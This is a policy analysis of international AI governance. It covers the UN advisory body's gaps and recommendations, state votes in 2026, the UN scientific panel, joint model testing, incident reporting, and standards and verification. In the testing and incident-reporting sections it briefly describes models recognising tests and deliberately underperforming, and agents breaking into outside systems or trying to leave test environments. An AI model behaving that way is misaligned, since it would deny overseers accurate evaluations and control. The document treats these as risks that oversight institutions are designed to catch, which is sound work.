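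The representation gap is about who takes part. The experts counted each country's memberships in seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They found that 118 countries were in none of them and seven were in all of them. The 118 include 25 of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and none of the 29 in the UN's Western group. The count of seven is much less informative, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been in all of them.

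The coordination gap has two parts. Separate initiatives may produce incompatible rules, and each UN agency sees only the part of AI handled by the national ministries it works with: telecommunications for the ITU, labour for the International Labour Organization, and education and culture for UNESCO.

The implementation gap is the difference between what governments promise and what happens. The experts wanted more follow-up and accountability, and noted that no global fund had the size and mandate to build AI capacity in poorer countries. They estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies.

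They made seven recommendations to close these gaps:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts, with a yearly report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appear.
2. A policy dialogue twice a year, where governments and others would compare rules and share serious incidents.
3. A standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards, evaluate them and point out what is missing.
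4. A network of training centres that would offer expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund to give countries a minimum of computing power, data and models.
6. A framework for AI training data, covering definitions, provenance and fair ways to exchange it.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest and advise the Secretary-General.

None of the seven would inspect a company or order it to do anything. The experts say they considered an international AI agency but were "not recommending this action currently". Their consultations had suggested that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to do this work. The experts preferred a network with a light central office, partly because they knew large international institutions are hard to build. But they write that if the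 risks become more acute, AI may require an institution with more resources and authority, including the power to verify and enforce.

### Did the experts abandon "form follows function"?

Global Partners Digital (GPD), one of the two groups behind the study by Canales and colleagues, criticises the UN advisory body (HLAB-AI) in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). GPD argues that the body set out in its interim report to identify which functions AI governance requires and when to introduce them, but that its final report instead fills gaps in existing arrangements. GPD calls the result piecemeal and worries that the new mechanisms will be irrelevant in such a crowded field. It also objects that harmonising norms gets less attention than before, and that a central office, probably in New York, could be harder for outsiders to influence than today's scattered forums.

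The final report confirms part of this. Its recommendations follow from the three gaps, and one chart matches each recommendation to the gap it should close. The seven functions now appear only in another chart and a few paragraphs of feedback, so readers have to work out for themselves which function the global fund performs. This matters because identifying a gap doesn't establish that filling it would be worthwhile. For example, a dialogue open to every state closes the representation gap as soon as it begins, even if it never changes how anyone builds or uses AI.

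GPD is less convincing on norms, because the standards exchange and the dialogue both deal with compatibility between national rules, although a register is a weaker tool than harmonisation. On the scientific panel, the experts did almost exactly what GPD asks. They specified three products and how often each should appear, named the audiences, and only then suggested 30 to 50 members. As in the interim report, they declined to copy the IPCC.

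The best defence of the final report is that "form follows function" means shaping a body to fit its tasks, not creating a body for every task straight away. Someone first has to check what already exists and what states would allow, and the experts did that. They dropped verification because there was no treaty to verify, and they proposed a register for standards because there were already so many. If the report had been bolder and recommended an agency, it might well have become just another proposal like the 49 that Maas and Villalobos collected.

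Later events partly support the modest approach. The panel and the dialogue both exist. So does a UN-supported capacity-building network of 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), but the fund was still only a proposal in November 2026. This suggests that states found parts of the package acceptable, which was the experts' aim, but it doesn't show whether the bodies will be irrelevant, as GPD fears. GPD seems right that the experts should have tied each recommendation to a function and ranked them, but wrong that the functions had disappeared.

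### What states accept in late 2026

The United States objects even to the mildest of these bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40-member scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. She said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, but promised support for like-minded countries that work together on AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ. Запад был против* (2026) reports that at the Security Council in September the US representative again rejected global governance of AI.

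China took the opposite side in the same debate, calling for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served an attempt by certain major powers to keep their technological lead through monopoly. He had been making the case for the UN since at least 2024, when he called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", as quoted in Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. A government can sincerely want the UN to discuss AI and still refuse to let foreign staff into its laboratories, so China's support for the UN doesn't amount to consent to inspection.

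Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and the US announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. So the US objects mainly to giving authority to a multilateral body, and much less to exchanging information with a rival.

Most other governments want action on AI. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where dpa-AFX reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral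 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants the framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight.

Mediafax describes the organisers' aim as common principles and methods that each country could adapt. They weren't seeking a treaty or binding rules. According to WAM, Guterres hoped the summit would advance a shared understanding of new risks, comparable assessments and common terms, lessons from serious incidents, and the capacity to test AI in local conditions. All of this could go ahead without anyone entering a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. "Independent oversight", however, could mean inspectors with a right of entry. Guterres can't steer the talks because he leaves office at the end of December.

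Countries were divided even on these softer tasks. In the same week the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft about the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian outlets put the abstentions at 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

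The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, and CNews reports that its sponsors also wanted to widen access for developing countries and prevent a monopoly by a few states and companies. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion had started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft, two months after its prime minister helped launch the Call for a new institution. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

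The 57 votes against do not mean that 57 governments oppose international work on AI. Most of the governments that voted in February backed the panel itself. The November vote was on a particular sponsor's text, which touched on technology transfer. To judge whether states will accept a function, a designer needs to look at votes on that function and consider who sponsored the text.

### What consent removes from the list

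Given these positions, the four functions get quite different results on the access test. The last column combines the three tests with the sequence from Jupille, Mattli and Snidal.

| Function | Does national action fall short? | Who does it already? | Will host states grant access? | What is left for international work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Partly: results must be comparable and reach other countries | National institutes and their network | Rarely needed for released models; uncertain for unreleased ones | Common methods and shared results: change the network |
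| Standards | Yes | ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE | Little access needed | A register and shared definitions: use existing bodies |
| Verification | Yes, most clearly | Nobody, for frontier developers | No sign of it from the United States or China | Nothing to operate yet: create a body only after states make commitments |
| Information sharing | Yes | OECD, the institutes' network, the UN dialogue | Voluntary reports only | One home for reports, plus urgent warnings: select a body, then change it |

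Verification has the strongest case for being done internationally, but it has to be excluded. Staff would need to enter laboratories in the United States and China, one of which rejects the whole idea, and they would have no agreed limit to check. A rule requiring American or Chinese companies to report incidents to an international body would fail for the same reason, but voluntary reporting is still possible.

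Testing before release has to be treated separately from testing after release, because the two need different access. Once a company sells a model through an API, an institute in Nairobi can usually pay to test it without the US government's permission. Before release, the institute can test the model only if the company cooperates and its government does not object. The cyber warning in the earlier example depends on this pre-release access, since it should reach agencies 14 days before release. States outside the United States and China could still start by testing released models and agreeing on methods, so that they have work to show when they ask for earlier access.

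Importing states have leverage as well as host governments. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Importing states could demand test results in the same way. This would work best for a large market such as the European Union, and would only reach models that companies want to sell there. A developer that keeps a model for its own use, or for its own government, would lose nothing by refusing.

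Functions that fail only the access test belong on a separate list, with the condition for reconsidering each one. The UN experts' condition, that risks become "more acute", is hard to use because any government can deny that it has been met. A better trigger for verification would be an event that everyone can see, such as the United States and China both accepting a limit on how they train or release models. Inspectors would then have a specific limit to check, and each government would have a reason to want the other inspected.

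## The work and staff behind assessment, testing and incident reporting

Verification has to wait until states agree on a limit, but governments can already collect evidence about AI models through scientific assessment, testing and incident reporting. All three involve experts and reports, but the daily work is very different, which is a reason not to give them to one team. A professor can assess research alongside a teaching job, while testers need sealed computers and long stretches of engineering time. An incident desk needs someone on call at night and on weekends.

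### Scientific assessment by the UN panel

In a scientific assessment, experts read the existing research, judge how reliable it is, and write up their findings for policymakers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does this for the UN. The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires one summary report a year and allows short briefs on particular themes. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can tell governments what the evidence suggests about a policy but can't recommend one. The panel does no experiments of its own, and its mandate excludes military AI.

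The UN took longer to choose the 40 members than the members took to write their first report. It opened applications in late September 2025 and received over 2,600 from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General sent a list of 40 to the General Assembly. The Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, UN Press reported. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep doing so.

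The Inquirer reported that the United States still complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint has some merit, because with about 65 applicants for every place, published criteria can't explain why the UN chose one qualified applicant over another.

The members first met on 3 March and had to finish by July, when the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance convened in Geneva. They elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs described the process to the General Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked seven themes, ranging from the science of AI to human rights, and joined the working group where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group circulated drafts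 and kept people to the schedule. Members could also read the other groups' drafts and sit in on their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions about the text. Most members had two or three meetings a week, on top of reading and drafting. They met in person once, for three days in Madrid.

Part-time experts can do this work because it divides into pieces that fit around another job. One member can read studies of AI in schools while another reads about cyberattacks. Most of the studies are public, nobody needs a laboratory, and drafts are usually not urgent. The members' other jobs also make them better at the work. Menna El-Assady, for example, is an assistant professor at ETH Zurich (UN News, 2026), and someone in that kind of post hears about a flawed experiment long before a correction is published. A full-time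 assessor would probably lose some of that contact with other researchers within a few years. But companies pay for much of the research in this field, as Ressa told the Assembly, so active researchers are more likely to have interests to disclose.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the people who arranged more than 60 online meetings and turned seven sets of drafts into one text. Staff from the UN's digital office coordinated the secretariat. Officials from the ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and other agencies served as rapporteurs. Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft, taking instructions about the text from the panel and answering to the university only on administrative matters. The UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. Founders of other bodies could easily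 copy this arrangement, which makes it harder for the editors' employer to influence what they write.

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to find this support within existing resources and encouraged donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or help in kind. Bengio asked governments at the June briefing to fund more in-person meetings.

### What the panel can't do

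Ressa warned delegates that 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre, so they should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members could challenge wording and put their disagreement on record, and the published text represents a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. Because governments don't approve the text, the panel avoids the pressure that Canales and colleagues criticised at the IPCC. But scientists can water down a finding on their own, and a minister who reads the report as the panel's best guess, rather than its minimum, will probably underestimate the risks.

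The panel also depends on evidence that other people have published. Its members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers can act before the evidence is good or wait until it may be too late. The members can do little to shorten the wait because they have no power to ask a company for unpublished test results. They can warn governments about a trend over several years, but they can't tell a water company that a model due out in two weeks can break into its control software. The UN's FAQ therefore overstates the panel's role when it calls it an "early-warning system".

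Diplomats largely set the panel's timetable. The July report was preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive one would follow in 2027. The panel has to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Members therefore have about ten months to produce the full version, which is reasonable for a literature review, but any experiment published in April will have to wait for a thematic brief or the following year's report.

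### The International AI Safety Report

An older series of reports on general-purpose AI, commissioned by countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, covers some of the same ground. One of them, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), brings together the evidence on what these systems can do, what risks they create and how to make them safer. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content.

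The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 authors, whereas governments nominated the advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but not its writers. The report lists the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, under "Secretariat". Working with the institute should help the writers understand test results, but it ties an international assessment to one government's institute. The UN secretariat has no testing laboratory, but it can draw on agencies that work on education, human rights and telecommunications.

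The UN panel's work overlaps considerably with the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Ressa told the Assembly that her panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of risks. On risks, the panel therefore partly summarised an existing summary. But it adds subjects such as farming, children's rights and neglected languages, and it gives countries outside the group of 29 a formal part in choosing the authors. Whether these additions justify a second assessment depends on whether those governments use it, and it is too early to tell after one preliminary report.

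### One test from start to finish

The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It called the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic". In the earlier example of a model that can help with cyberattacks, a national institute might agree to test, before release, whether the model can break into the software that runs a water supply, and to send the result to other countries.

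The institute first needs an agreement with the developer on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and whether the safety filters will be on. If the filters are on, the model may refuse to carry out attacks, and the testers will learn about the filters rather than the model's abilities. An attacker who gets around the filters will have those abilities, so the testers should ask for the model with the filters on and off. If the developer supplies an early version and keeps improving it, the testers may describe a version that nobody will use.

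The agreement also has to protect both sides' confidential information. The company will want to protect an unreleased product, and the institute will want the company not to read its test questions in the server logs, because they could end up in the next model's training data. The institute also needs the right to report a bad result without the company's permission. A lawyer can draft most of this, but an engineer has to help define terms such as "access to the model", which could otherwise mean only fifty requests a day.

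Next, a specialist in industrial control systems chooses the software for the test, and security engineers build a copy of a water company's network with flaws for the model to find. They decide what counts as success, such as shutting down a simulated pump. They also give the model tools, because an attacker would. The UN panel's members argue that testers should examine the whole system, including the tools, the surroundings and the users, because testing the model alone gives an incomplete picture. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with good ones, so engineers have to keep improving the tools before concluding that the model can't do the task. They also have to keep their tasks unpublished and replace them regularly, because the model may otherwise have seen the solutions during training.

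The testers then run the tasks many times, because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose it fails to stop the pump 20 times in a row. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 14 per cent. So after 20 failures, testers can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence a model that succeeds almost one time in seven, and an attacker could keep trying. To rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, they would need about 300 failures in a row.

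With 30 tasks, that makes 9,000 attempts. If each lasts two hours, running them one after another would take just over two years. An institute that can run 200 at once would finish in under four days. This is one reason testing needs a lot of computing power, and engineers who can keep 200 simulated water companies running at once.

The test also needs a secure facility, because the engineers are asking a capable model to break into test systems, and it may break into real ones if it can reach the internet. The engineers will also store the unreleased model's output, which could include working attack code.

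After the runs, specialists read the logs to find out why the model succeeded or failed. It may have failed because the task was too hard, the model refused, or a tool crashed. It may have succeeded by finding a password that an engineer had left in a file. The UN panel's members warn that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results, so reviewers must also look for signs that the model deliberately underperformed. Software can sort thousands of logs, but someone who understands control systems should read the important ones and check a sample of the rest.

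Finally, the staff write several versions of the report. The national cyber-security agencies get the short standard form. The developer gets the technical details and a chance to correct factual errors, but not to negotiate the conclusion. If the model has found a new flaw in real software, the company that makes the software needs to know before anyone else.

If the developer grants access three weeks before release and the agencies must have the result two weeks before release, the testers have one week. The runs take nearly four days, leaving about three to read the logs and write the report. The tasks, tools and copied network therefore have to be ready before the model arrives. A professor available two afternoons a week would miss most of the testing, so the institute needs full-time staff who maintain the tests between releases.

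### Joint tests by the national institutes

Several governments' institutes have practised testing together. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members explain that they have refocused on the science behind evaluation. Their main task is to agree on how to test, and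 each government still runs its own institute.

In a first pilot, they tested the same model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They wrote down their methods, fixed bugs together and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published findings about procedure rather than the model's scores. Small differences in procedure matter a lot. If one platform marks "about 40" as correct and the other accepts only "40", the same model will score higher in one country than in the other.

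In their next exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025, the members tested models in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise as a test of how well models follow safety rules in each language. Testing only in English can miss serious failures. The UN panel's report gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Few institutes employ someone who speaks Tigrinya and understands medicine. A network can share such people, which is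 probably the best practical argument for joint testing.

The same three countries led the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested agents, or AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The problems it covered included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The members later met in Seoul to continue work on common practice, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* came with a shared best-practice document.

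These exercises are good evidence that institutes as far apart as Nairobi and Tokyo can work on a common method, but much weaker evidence that the network could warn anyone about a new model, because the members were trying to improve their methods, not deliver a result before a release. The UK AI Security Institute names participants from nine members in the third exercise, and the Australian department lists participants in the language tests. The United States is on neither list. A warning service would depend heavily on American companies, so its founders would have to secure access that these exercises didn't require.

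An international body without such access can still test released models. It can repeat public tests, check a company's claims and test languages that the company neglected. But it will get the model too late to warn anyone before release, the filters will be on, and the terms of use may forbid attempts at hacking. It may not know when the company changes the model. And if the tests are public, a model may score well only because its training data included the answers.

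A second laboratory would be a poor use of money for most founders. They could ask the institutes that already have access to run the tests, and hire a small team of engineers to compare methods and put the results into a common form. The team would still need the technical skill to notice when an institute's result looks wrong.

### Reporting incidents

Testers try to find problems before a release. Incident reporting covers the problems they miss, and in 2026 it also had to cover problems that began during tests. Some of the break-ins that prompted the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models became public only weeks or months later, and no international body was responsible for passing on a warning in the meantime.

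A reporting system needs a definition of an incident that an engineer can apply without legal advice. The definition should name something the engineer can see in the logs, such as an AI agent reaching a computer system that its operator hadn't authorised it to use. "Serious harm caused by AI" is a bad definition, because in the first few hours nobody knows how serious the harm is or what caused it. The definition also has to cover tests and a company's internal use of its models, because a rule that applied only to products on the market could have missed the 2026 break-ins.

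The reporting desk should accept reports from victims, national cyber-security agencies and testing institutes as well as developers. Developers are the obvious source because they have the logs, but the victim may notice an incident first, and each may have only part of the evidence. For example, a hospital may see strange traffic on its network while the developer sees an agent that did surprisingly well in a test. Testing institutes would sometimes have to report their own experiments, which can also go wrong.

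The reports then have to reach someone who can act. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, each country keeps a national office that the WHO can reach at any time, and must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. An AI body would need a similar list of contacts, and someone to call the numbers regularly to check that they still work. In low-income countries, where AI incident teams are scarce, many calls would probably reach nobody, so the body would need a regional partner or a general cyber-security team to call instead.

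Confidentiality is harder to arrange, since people are less candid when their reports could get them punished. In American aviation, NASA partly solves this by collecting pilots' safety reports for the regulator and removing the names before the regulator sees them. An AI desk could do the same for near misses. After a break-in, it couldn't hide everything, because the victim needs to know who got in and how. The desk could give the victim the full technical details, send other countries a version without the company's name, and publish only totals.

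A draft set of rules might look like this. The deadlines are examples for negotiators to change.

| Event | Who reports | Deadline | Who gets the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outside system without authorisation | Developer, tester or victim | 24 hours after discovery, with a full account in 30 days | The victim and its national cyber-security agency |
| Criminals use a model in an attack on infrastructure | National cyber-security agency | 24 hours after discovery | Agencies in other countries that use the same software |
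| An agent tries to leave a test and fails | Developer or tester | Once a month | Analysts, with names removed |

The 24-hour report should be a few lines covering what happened, which systems are affected, and whether the incident is still going on. It should not require an explanation of the cause, because people who have to give one will wait to report until they know it.

If the deadline for reporting an incident starts at discovery, it may never start for a company that doesn't check its logs. The rules therefore also need to require companies to monitor their agents and keep logs. An international body can't currently impose this on American or Chinese companies, but it could make it a condition of membership. Companies that monitor their agents and report promptly would receive warnings about other members' incidents. This might persuade some companies to join, although those with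 something embarrassing to hide could still stay out.

The work calls for two kinds of staff. One is duty officers, who receive urgent reports, check that they are genuine and warn the right people. They need a secure channel, a clear checklist and the authority to send a warning without asking the member states first. They work in shifts, and covering one post day and night takes about five people.

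Analysts can work office hours. They work out whether a hospital's report and a developer's report describe the same event, and they look for patterns across cases. If three companies report that agents escaped through the same testing software, the analysts should notice and tell everyone else who uses it. They need enough technical skill to read an agent's logs, which can run to thousands of pages. Their equipment is cheap compared with a testing laboratory's, because the desk never has to run a frontier model.

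### Signs of a mismatch

A body is poorly designed when its tasks don't suit its staff. Asking the UN panel to test models would be the simplest example. Its members live on five continents and have other jobs, and they have no secure facility and no agreement with any developer. At most, they could commission a test or read someone else's results, and they can already read any results that are public.

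Governments have so far pressed the panel to give advice. At the June briefing, the Philippines asked for specific recommendations for developing countries, and Kenya said it was looking forward to the panel's recommendation. The panel's mandate doesn't allow it to make any. Both requests were reasonable, since a research summary that doesn't say what to do is of limited use to a small ministry. But the General Assembly would have to give the job of advising to someone else, perhaps policy staff who use the panel's findings to advise one country at a time. If the scientists gave the advice themselves, governments would soon start arguing over who sits on the panel.

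It is safer for a testing team to report its measurements and for officials with political authority to decide what to do about them. Suppose the team's engineers find that a model has passed a capability threshold and then have to persuade the company to delay the release. They will need the company's cooperation again in three months, so they have a reason to soften the finding. They may also be bad at bargaining, since they weren't hired for it.

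Designers can check whether an incident desk suits its institution by asking who is allowed to send a warning on a Saturday night. If a committee of member states has to approve it, the desk will be too slow, however good its staff are. A desk inside the agency that fines companies can act quickly but may receive very few incident reports. If the duty officers also have to write the annual report, they will do one job badly, most likely the report in a busy month and the warnings when the report is due.

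## The work and staff behind standards and verification

Suppose an institute's testers report that a new model shut down a simulated water company in 3 per cent of its attempts. They can't tell a minister whether that rate is too high, because the answer depends on how much risk the country will accept. The minister also can't compare the figure with one from abroad unless both institutes used the same method. Governments need standards for acceptable risk and for test methods before they can verify anything, because an inspector has to know what the limit is and how to measure it.

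### Technical and political standards

A technical standard sets out how to measure something. For the water-company test, it would specify the number of attempts, the tools the model gets, and what counts as stopping a pump. A political standard sets how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might bar developers from releasing a model that succeeds more than 1 per cent of the time.

Engineers can settle most arguments over a technical standard by experiment. If two institutes prefer different methods, they can run both on the same model and see which gives more consistent results. The drafting group needs testers, a statistician, and an editor who can write instructions that a stranger can follow correctly. A large majority with published reasons should be enough to adopt a method, without national vetoes, because a country loses little by accepting its second choice and the group can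 replace a method that turns out badly.

Governments cannot determine by experiment whether 1 per cent is the right limit. A country whose water companies run old software may want 0.1 per cent, while one with a large AI industry may accept 5 per cent. Ministers or senior regulators have to choose the limit, advised by economists, lawyers and security officials. Consensus is slow, but it makes more sense here than voting, because an outvoted government can decline to enforce the limit at home.

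Some standards mix political and technical decisions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform). Politicians chose that threshold, but engineers decide which calculations count toward it. If they leave out the computing that a company spent on generating training data, a model can fall below the threshold without any government agreeing to the change. Engineers who propose a new counting rule should therefore tell the political committee which models it would add or remove.

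### How the Basel Committee writes a standard

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum safety standards for banks, has a well-documented procedure that an AI body could adapt. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors. Under its *Charter*, each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit their institution, such as a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor.

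At the Basel Committee, technical experts from the member institutions draft standards in working groups, under the direction of more senior staff. The secretariat consists mostly of bank supervisors on temporary loan from the members. The experts also run impact studies to help set the numbers in the standards, according to the Committee's *Policy development and implementation review*. An AI group could similarly apply a draft test to last year's models to see which ones would have failed.

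The Committee then publishes the draft and normally gives the public 90 days to comment, or 45 for a technical amendment. It also publishes the responses, unless the sender asks for confidentiality. The Committee adopts standards by consensus at its meetings, generally held three times a year, and major decisions also go to the heads of the member institutions for endorsement. The standards have no legal force, but members promise to write them into their own rules by an agreed date and may set stricter ones.

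The Committee also checks whether members have kept that promise. Each member fills in a questionnaire, and assessors compare its national rules with the standard. ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50* recounts that some members complained these assessments were too mechanical, and that the assessors found parts of the standards ambiguous. Such ambiguities are a good reason to assess implementation early. Drafters often miss them because they know what they meant, but an assessor can find them by comparing two countries' rules.

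In principle the Committee could release a draft after one meeting and adopt it at the next, about four months later, although national rule-making would take more time. AI standards would need revising more often than this pace comfortably allows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest models today could cover many ordinary ones in two years. The EU can update its threshold, but the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. An AI body could copy Basel's shorter consultation when changing test methods, and reconsider the political limits on a fixed date each year.

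### How OECD countries review each other

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention commits its 46 parties to punishing people and companies that bribe foreign officials. Each government lets the others examine whether it does so. The OECD (2023) sets out the steps in its guide to the current round of reviews.

Two other member countries lead each review, and where possible one of them should have a legal system similar to that of the country under review. Each lead country normally sends two experts, who work with OECD staff. The team reads the government's answers to a long questionnaire, then spends two to four days in the country meeting officials, judges, companies and civil society groups. OECD staff write the first draft, the visiting experts decide on changes, and the government under review can correct mistakes. All the members then discuss the text in up to three readings before publishing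 it. The government must report back in writing within 24 months.

Under "consensus minus one", the rule that Ramos recommends for AI, the reviewed government can't veto the report but can insist that its views be included. Any other member can still veto the report, so the rule restrains a government less if it has a loyal ally. The rule applies only to these reports, not to the group's other decisions, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. The OECD suspended Russia from the group's work in 2022 but kept it under review, which suggests that peer review can continue after political relations have broken down.

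Under a principle called functional equivalence, countries can pass different laws as long as reviewers find that the laws produce comparable results. For AI, one government could require a licence before a model is released, while another could require developers to buy insurance from firms that demand a test. Reviewers would accept either approach if developers in both countries actually had their models tested.

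Peer review is fairly cheap for the organisation that runs it. The lead countries pay for their experts' travel, the reviewed country pays for hosting the visit, and the OECD covers only its own staff. But it takes a lot of national experts' time, since reviewing 46 countries in five to seven years means seven to nine reviews a year, with four experts on each. The review cycle is also too slow for AI, because a country reviewed in 2027 might not have another visit until 2034. An AI body could review fewer commitments more often, perhaps only the rule on testing before release.

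A more serious problem is that governments can withhold information from OECD reviewers if their own laws protect it. In an AI review, national security law could cover much of what the reviewers most want to see. Government officials may also attend the sessions with companies and civil society groups, though they shouldn't intervene. An engineer who knew a company had skipped a test might well keep quiet with an official in the room.

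### National counterparts for AI

*Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* points out that the committee consists of officials from technical authorities rather than representatives of governments. When these officials agree on a rule, most of them can help apply it at home to banks they already supervise. Ramos doubts that AI has national officials who could work this way.

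Ramos is too pessimistic about technical standards. The heads of testing at the institutes in London, Tokyo and Singapore do similar work and have already compared methods on the same models, so they could form a working group now. But the British institute tests unreleased models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require this, so its director could commit Britain to a testing method but not to blocking a release.

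The United States has no counterpart to a bank supervisor for AI companies, and the nearest substitute for now is an auditor whom the company itself hires. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for external auditors, but it doesn't specify what the auditors must test or name an agency to supervise them, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. The companies have since promised to have auditors by the end of December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Those dates come from a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

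A Basel-style committee of institutes could therefore write the technical standards, but ministers would have to agree on the limits and then work out which domestic agency can enforce them. Peer review, by contrast, doesn't require countries to have matching regulators, because the OECD's questionnaire goes to the government as a whole and the visiting reviewers talk to whichever agencies deal with bribery. Countries do have to join and commit to the reviews, and in slides from 2024 the OECD listed China, India and Indonesia as the only G20 countries that take no part in its bribery group.

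### What inspectors would have to prove

The work of verification depends on the commitment being checked. Peer reviewers can find out whether a government has a rule and an agency to enforce it, but not how a company used its chips in a given month, which is the harder part of verification.

If a state promises that nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size, inspectors have to account for every large group of AI chips in the country to show that no such training took place. A promise to test models before release is easier to check, because each test leaves a dated report and a tester who can answer questions. If the promise is to protect model weights from theft, inspectors can visit the building where the weights are stored, examine the access controls and hire people to try to break in.

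Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the checking of large-scale computing into four tasks:

1. Confirm that models and their outputs came from the computing work that the company declared.
2. Confirm that those models have the required properties, such as a passing test result.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work.
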